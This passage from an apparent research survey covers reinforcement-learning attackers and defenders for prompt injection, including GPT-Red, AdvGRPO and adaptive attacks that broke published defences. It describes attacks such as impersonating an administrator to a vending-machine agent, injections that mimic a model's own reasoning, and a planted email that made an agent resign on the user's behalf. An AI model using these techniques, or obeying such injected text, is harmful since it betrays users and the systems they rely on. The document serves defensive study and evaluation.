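At 300 steps, the two attackers succeed at similar rates against their own defenders, but one succeeds nearly five times as often as the other against other targets. An attacker's success rate during co-training is therefore a poor measure of its ability, since a low rate can result from either a weak attacker or a strong defender.

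By step 300, training had made MAGIC's attacker worse against its partner defender as well as against other models, so it had not simply specialised in its partner. The untrained attacker succeeded 10.5% of the time against MAGIC's defender. The decline may be because, once a defender blocks nearly everything, few groups of attacks contain a success, and the attacker's updates come mostly from noise or from other parts of the reward. DACE adds a reward for neglected combinations of attack style and type of harm, which may have kept its attacker exploring.

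### Keeping the two sides in balance

Training can suffer when the attacker and defender share one set of weights. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured the updates from the two roles and found that they pulled the shared weights in opposing directions. It therefore gives each role its own adapter, a small set of additional weights. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses two separate models and reports that GRPO was unstable in this setting.

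In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) made GRPO work with a method called AdvGRPO. They trained the attacker alone before co-training began. Otherwise the defender quickly dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. The two models then took turns, each receiving ten updates while the other stayed fixed.

AdvGRPO also normalises each part of the reward separately before combining them. Suppose that, within a group, the standard deviation is 0.4 for the scores of the target's answers and 0.04 for the scores of the attacker's prompt quality. If the two vary independently and are added before normalisation, the answer scores account for 99% of the variance, and the prompt scores have little effect. Normalising them separately gives both the same spread. However, it also magnifies trivial differences, much as GRPO magnified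 the small format bonus in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

Bullwinkel and colleagues removed one part at a time to find out what each contributed, and trained each version three times. The table gives the defender's average rate of harmful answers and the standard deviation across the three runs.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% |
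| Rewards combined before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% |
| Alternating after every update | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% |
| No attacker training beforehand | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% |

Every version trained stably, meaning the defender stayed helpful on harmless requests, so none of the three parts was necessary for stability. The full method produced the safest defender on average, but each version had only three runs and results varied widely, so most of the differences could be chance. AdvGRPO's attacker still narrowed to a few ways of framing requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this may be why the defender remained weak against DAN, a collection of jailbreaks written in other styles.

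### GPT-Red and its many defenders

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacker model that started from GPT-5.5, against many defenders. In each episode, the attacker receives a goal, a place to put its text and one defender. It can test drafts on that defender and study the responses before it submits a final attack. Automatic checks give zero reward to attacks that break the rules, for example by editing something a real outsider could not reach. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and completing the user's task.

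In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders that were robust to different things, it learned to probe for each one's weakness. When OpenAI tried attacks found against one of nine frozen defenders on the other eight, they did not always work. Rewarding a single text for breaking several fixed targets favours attacks that transfer, whereas training against many defenders allows attacks that are specific to one defender, and the attacker's skill at searching carries over to new ones.

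OpenAI also tried training only the attacker. This attacker was better mainly against the defender it had trained on, worse against others, and more prone to narrowing its range of attacks. In a self-play run on one type of task, later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every saved defender, so the attacker had not forgotten how to break old defenders. Checking whether the defenders forgot old attacks requires a different comparison, of early attackers against late defenders.

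GPT-Red beat human red-teamers by 84% to 13% in scenarios from a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Part of its lead comes from being able to test draft attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, and did much better once it could query the target. OpenAI cautions that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

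GPT-Red's attack on the AI-run vending machine also depended on practice in a simulation, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It achieved three goals on the real machine: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. In its message, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and reported in July 2026 that new safeguards were being tested.

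An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack in which the injected text imitates the target's private reasoning, so the target treats the text as its own thoughts. These attacks succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and under 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Other researchers found the same class independently, so the fix addresses a weakness that outsiders could have exploited.

### What a 0.05% failure rate leaves open

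GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. That figure does not cover indirect injections, such as a malicious email. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that the stronger indirect attacks succeed about 3.8% of the time.

The 0.05% is also an average over attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. If instead the attack always worked in one scenario in 2,000 and never in the rest, repeating it in the same scenario would not improve the attacker's chances. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such rates describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

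The larger uncertainty comes from the order of training. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The defender therefore trained last, like the assistant in the cycling example just after it has retrained and the attacker's success has dropped to 10%. GPT-5.6 had not seen the test environments before, but it had already trained on GPT-Red's usual kinds of attack.

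In harder tests with indirect injections, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back whole datasets and all of agentic coding from training. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks across these tests. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, but the result depends heavily on which of GPT-Red's attacks the test includes.

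Tests with other attackers gave less favourable results. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, reported that indirect injections broke GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5 (figures reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026). Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already contributed to GPT-5.5's training, so this comparison does not measure GPT-Red's whole effect, but it suggests that the latest round of training brought little protection against attacks from another source. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) likewise found that models resisted fewer attacks as the attacker became stronger.

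An attacker that trains against the new defender could also do far better than one that does not. When Yin and colleagues began training their attacker against GPT-5.6-Terra, it broke 6.1% of cases within ten attempts, and it eventually reached 45.0%. On Sol, it broke 7.3% without any training there, slightly more than it first did on Terra. Sol may prove harder to learn against, but a low initial rate is no evidence of that. Yin and colleagues did not have the budget to train against Sol.

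## What a learned attack shows about a system's security

Two opposite conclusions that readers might draw from these results rest on premises that hold only in some circumstances. The first conclusion is that learned attacks are too specialised to threaten real systems, and the second is that a defence is useless once a trained attacker has broken it.

### The case that learned attacks matter little

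The reassuring argument has four premises:

1. Training makes an attacker rely on quirks of its training target.
2. Deployed systems differ from that target.
3. An attack that relies on a quirk fails on a system without it.
4. The attacker cannot learn from the deployed system.

If all four hold, learned attacks pose little threat to deployed systems.

Attackers come to rely on quirks of the training target, but they also learn attacks that work elsewhere, as the Terra attacker's success on six unfamiliar models showed. Whether the deployed system differs from the training target depends on who is attacking. A developer's own red team can train against the exact release. An outsider can often pay to use the same model through its public interface, and then has to guess only the deployed system's instructions, tools and filters.

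Researchers make different assumptions about what an outsider can learn from the deployed system. Chen and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker cannot see whether the user's task still gets done, and so has to develop attacks offline on substitute models. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, assume that the attacker can at least count successes, since someone who redirects payments to their own account will see the money arrive. Their attacker does not know which defence is in place or what the user will ask. A language model writes an injection, is given the number of user requests, out of several, that the injection hijacked, and uses that count to write the next one.

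Six rounds of this were enough to find some weaknesses that fixed attacks missed. On Gemini-2.5-Flash protected by a filter called PIGuard, the benchmark's fixed injection never worked, while the new injections succeeded 4.6% of the time. With DRIFT, a defence that restricts the agent's tool calls, the success rate was 3.9% for the fixed injection and 9.0% for the new ones.

Whether an outsider can tell that an attack worked depends on its goal. A stranger who got the email assistant to forward a private message would receive the message, but one who got it to label a newsletter would not know it had worked. An outsider who can open an account on the same service could test either attack on their own mailbox.

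The risk from an attack also depends on how many times it is tried. Suppose an update cuts an attack's success rate from 80% to 1%. An attacker who sends it to 500 people would still expect about five successes, and would have a 99% chance of at least one if the outcomes were independent. A company that serves all 500 people therefore still has a security problem, even though the risk to each person is small.

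Retraining can recover much of the success an attacker loses when the target changes, but it costs money. A run on the scale of Wen and colleagues' 99,000 attacks would cost about $5,000 if each test of the agent cost five cents, and the provider might block the account long before the run finished. Yin and colleagues did not train against GPT-5.6-Sol because of the cost, but training against GPT-5.6-Terra raised their attacker's single-attempt success rate from 1.9% to 29.2% on the GitHub tasks used in training.

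The reassuring argument therefore applies well to an outsider with no account, few attempts and no budget for retraining. It applies to a persistent outsider only if the developer changes the system before the retraining succeeds.

### Patching faster than attackers adapt

In December 2025, OpenAI described how it tries to stay ahead of outside attackers with the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. When its trained attacker finds a new class of injection that works, the company improves its monitoring and safety instructions. It also trains new versions of the agent against that attacker, prioritising the attacks that currently succeed. If outsiders begin to use a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it and put it through the same process.

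In OpenAI's example, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. The company used the attack to strengthen the agent.

A simple model shows what patching speed can achieve. Suppose an outsider needs A days after each patch to find a new attack, and the developer needs D days after the attack's first use to detect and fix it. The share of time during which the outsider has a working attack is

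D / (A + D)

With A = 20 and D = 10, this is 33%. Either halving the developer's response time to 5 days or doubling the outsider's search time to 40 days lowers it to 20%. If the developer finds and fixes an attack before any outsider does, that attack adds nothing to the total.

The model assumes that somebody notices the attack and that every patch holds. An attack with no visible effect could remain in use for months, and if a later update weakens an old patch, the outsider can reuse an old attack without searching for a new one. OpenAI's account describes the process but does not show how well it works, because it omits the time from discovery to release and the success rates before and after the update. The company thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and aims to make attacks more difficult and costly.

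### The case that a broken defence is worthless

The pessimistic argument has three premises:

1. A trained attacker succeeded against the defence.
2. Real adversaries can match that attacker.
3. A defence that some adversary can defeat gives no protection.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

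Only four of the 12 defences faced an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker had 32 sessions for each test case and revised its attack over five rounds in each session, or 160 attempts in all. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a defensive prompt found by optimisation, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, which trains a model to ignore injections, and Data Sentinel, a detector that checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden key after reading the suspicious text.

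The other eight defences were tested with an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites promising attacks, with up to 800 queries per scenario, and with a public competition that had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The table shows the search results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The model is Gemini-2.5 Pro in every row except the last, where the defence is a fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B. The median counts only scenarios the search broke, and the final column gives the agent's success at ordinary tasks.

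| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adapted attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | Detects injections | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Detects injections | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
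| PIGuard | Detects injections | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | Detects injections | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares tool calls | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard or MELON, but both defences failed in most scenarios once the attack adapted. The successful searches were also short, so an adversary would not need the full 800 queries in most scenarios.

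The successes were probably genuine, because Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand. They had seen the need for this in a run against StruQ, where the attacker could choose both the phrase the model was supposed to output and the surrounding text. The attacker learned to repeat one string many times. Language models tend to continue such repetition, so the attack scored highly without giving meaningful evidence about the defence.

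Real adversaries may not have the same advantages. Nasr and colleagues gave the search the detector's confidence score when it attacked a detector, and gave the trained attacker the methods section of the paper describing each defence. They did this because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, rather than how hard it was to break. The defences might still have failed against attackers with less information. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when given no information about the defence and 95% when given full information.

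A defence that can be beaten may still give some protection. To measure how much, a developer has to run the same attack with and without it. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 47% of the time with Spotlighting, which did not reduce the agent's success at ordinary tasks. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but a defence that forces an attacker to spend more can still be useful alongside fast patching. Similarly, they say that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks, even though an adaptive attacker gets past several at once.

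The 12 defences also exclude an important type, systems that plan their actions before reading untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues skipped these because attacks on them were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Ma and colleagues tested several defences that restrict what an agent may do. Three of them, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of user task. Progent and ROPE lowered success at ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points, but DRIFT lowered it from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The attacks used a small search budget, so a stronger attacker might do better. Even so, the results give a developer who has seen one detector fail good reason to consider limiting the agent's actions.

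### When the attacker fails in training

A defence can have value even if an attack succeeds, and a failed attack does not show that the defence is secure. Nasr and colleagues' search broke 69% of the 29 scenarios that it and human participants both attempted, while at least one participant broke each scenario. A trained attacker can also fail because it never received anything to learn from.

GRPO learns only from groups that contain both a success and a failure. If each attack succeeds with probability s, a group of K attacks contains both with probability 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K. For K = 8, this is 57% when s = 0.1 but only 0.8% when s = 0.001. In one pass over 180 tasks, the attacker would get about 103 useful groups in the first case and one or two in the second. A defence that stops 999 attacks in 1,000 can therefore keep the attacker from learning, in which case the final success rate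 will be close to zero even if better attacks exist.

The measured success rate of a learned attack can depend heavily on the algorithm used to train the attacker. *PISmith* compares three ways of training the same attacker model on the same data against Meta-SecAlign-8B. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, the single-attempt success rate was 5% with standard GRPO, 48% with RL-Hammer and 87% with the paper's own method, which combines an entropy bonus with extra weight for rare successes. Removing the bonus lowered the rate to 9%, and removing the extra weight lowered it to 57%. A developer who had used only standard GRPO would have reported that the defence stopped 95% of attacks.

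Even the better algorithm needs a successful attack to start learning. This is why Yin and colleagues got 0% when they trained directly against GPT-5.6-Terra, but an ASR@10 of 45.0% when they trained on easier targets first. Before any training on Terra, an attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against it. An attacker trained further on GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded 1.9% of the time, which was enough to start learning on Terra.

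The 1,800 failures do not show that success was impossible. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.17% would be consistent with that result at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker would have an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. A success rate too low for training can therefore be high enough for someone who sends malicious emails in bulk.

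Two studies that used RL-Hammer against GPT-5.6-Luna also got very different results. Yin and colleagues' attacker never succeeded, while an attacker trained by Shilov and colleagues succeeded 36% of the time. Yin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the easier second target and tested on AgentDyn's long tasks. Shilov and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the second target and tested on InjecAgent, where they judged success by the first tool call alone. The two attackers also started from different models, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. Either result alone would have been misleading about how well Luna resists trained attackers.

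The same problem affects the evidence for Heads of Security, Shilov and colleagues' own defence. At medium reasoning effort, the attacker trained against it did worse than one trained against SecAlign, probably because it had too few successes to learn from. The SecAlign attacker, which succeeded 10% of the time, would be a better starting point for a new run, since 57% of its groups would be useful if it succeeded at that rate on every task. Shilov and colleagues report no attacker that started this way, so a trained attacker may be able to succeed much more than 10% of the time.

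A failed run is better evidence of security if the attacker started with some successes and then stopped improving. The evidence is also stronger if the same method, with the same budget, breaks the system when the defence is switched off. Otherwise, the run may have failed because of a problem with the attacker's training.

### Broken outputs that looked like security

An attack can also appear to fail because the target has stopped working, as Llama-3.3-70B defended with SecAlign did in one prompt format. SecAlign's own evaluation used this format and reported a 0.5% attack success rate on InjecAgent. In this format, the agent writes its reasoning and tool calls as plain text, and a program classifies each output as a successful attack, a valid output that ignored the attack, or an invalid output. Invalid outputs count as failed attacks.

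When Shilov and colleagues repeated the test on 100 cases under several settings, 90% to 95% of SecAlign's outputs were invalid, compared with 12% to 25% for the undefended model. The format places the tool descriptions and the user's request in the part of the prompt that SecAlign learned to distrust, but moving them to the trusted part did not help.

In one setting, one attack succeeded in 100 cases, but only five outputs were valid, so the success rate was 1% of all cases and 20% of valid outputs. Five outputs are too few for a reliable estimate. In a larger test with 510 cases, no attack succeeded, but only 46 outputs were valid. If those 46 are typical of the model's valid outputs, the true success rate could be as high as 6%. No successes in 510 valid outputs would have ruled out a rate above 0.6%.

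In the recheck, SecAlign still helped against the fixed attack, but less than the original figure suggested. In the model's native tool-calling format, the attack succeeded 5% of the time with SecAlign and 16% without it.

### What a sound evaluation reports

An evaluation should score attacks with at least one judge that was not used in training, as in TRACE's cross-judge test, and people should read a sample of the results. The evaluation should also test several checkpoints of the attacker on targets that were not used in training, choosing the best checkpoint on one target and reporting its success on another.

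Testing a new defence only against old attackers is not enough. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a defender together with attackers that revise their injections as the agent works. On 1,187 test cases, the attack success rate fell from 41.3% for the original model to 0.2% for the final one. The attacker's weights were frozen in this test, so the result shows how well the defender resists one skilled attacker, but not a retrained one. The researchers therefore examine the defender's robustness to further attacks separately.

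A retrained attacker's result should be reported with its budget, including the number of attempts on the target, the starting model and what the attacker could observe. A comparison can still be unfair when the budgets are equal. Ma and colleagues gave every method as many test runs as six rounds of their own search. Against an older model, GPT-4o-mini, with no defence, their search succeeded 52.4% of the time, while the best of four other methods, two of them trained by reinforcement learning, reached 23.1%. Their search can use each result immediately, whereas reinforcement learning may need thousands of attempts before it improves. The comparison is therefore useful for judging an adversary with little access, but it helps little in judging one who has the resources for a full training run.

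Evaluators should also report which strategies worked and on which tasks, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Ma and colleagues grouped tasks by how much the user left to the agent. On undefended Gemini-2.5-Flash, the fixed attack succeeded 83.3% of the time when the user asked the agent to do whatever outside content specified, such as the items on a to-do list. The rates for the two more precise types of request were 54.6% and 36.2%. OpenAI similarly advises Atlas users to avoid broad instructions.

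A defended model's usefulness on ordinary tasks needs testing in more than one prompt format, because a test in one format can miss a large loss. On a set of school mathematics problems, SecAlign scored 92.2% when the prompt contained only the question, about the same as the undefended model. With one worked example in the prompt, SecAlign scored 2.0% and the undefended model scored 93.7%.

Success at the user's task during an attack can also be misleading, because the agent may complete the attacker's task as well. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues count the runs in which the agent completes only the user's task. Under attack, their original model completed 61.1% of user tasks, but only 39.6% without also completing the attacker's task. For the final model, the figures were 76.5% and 76.2%.

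For the email assistant, a report on a new defence might look like this, with invented figures:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Success on the training assistant, according to the training judge | 90% |
| Success in the same runs, according to a mailbox check | 80% |
| Success of the final attacker on the newly defended assistant | 12% |
| Success of the best earlier copy, chosen on a different assistant | 20% |
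| Success after 20,000 further training attempts on the defended assistant | 55% |
| Strategies behind those successes | 4, with one responsible for 70% |
| Ordinary tasks completed without an attack, before and after the defence | 94% and 91% |

If the developer mainly worries that someone will steal the old attacker, the most relevant success rate is 20%. For an adversary who can practise on the product, the relevant rate is 55%. Blocking the most common strategy would stop 70% of the successes found so far, but a retrained attacker could shift to the other three strategies, so the developer would need to repeat the training run after the patch.
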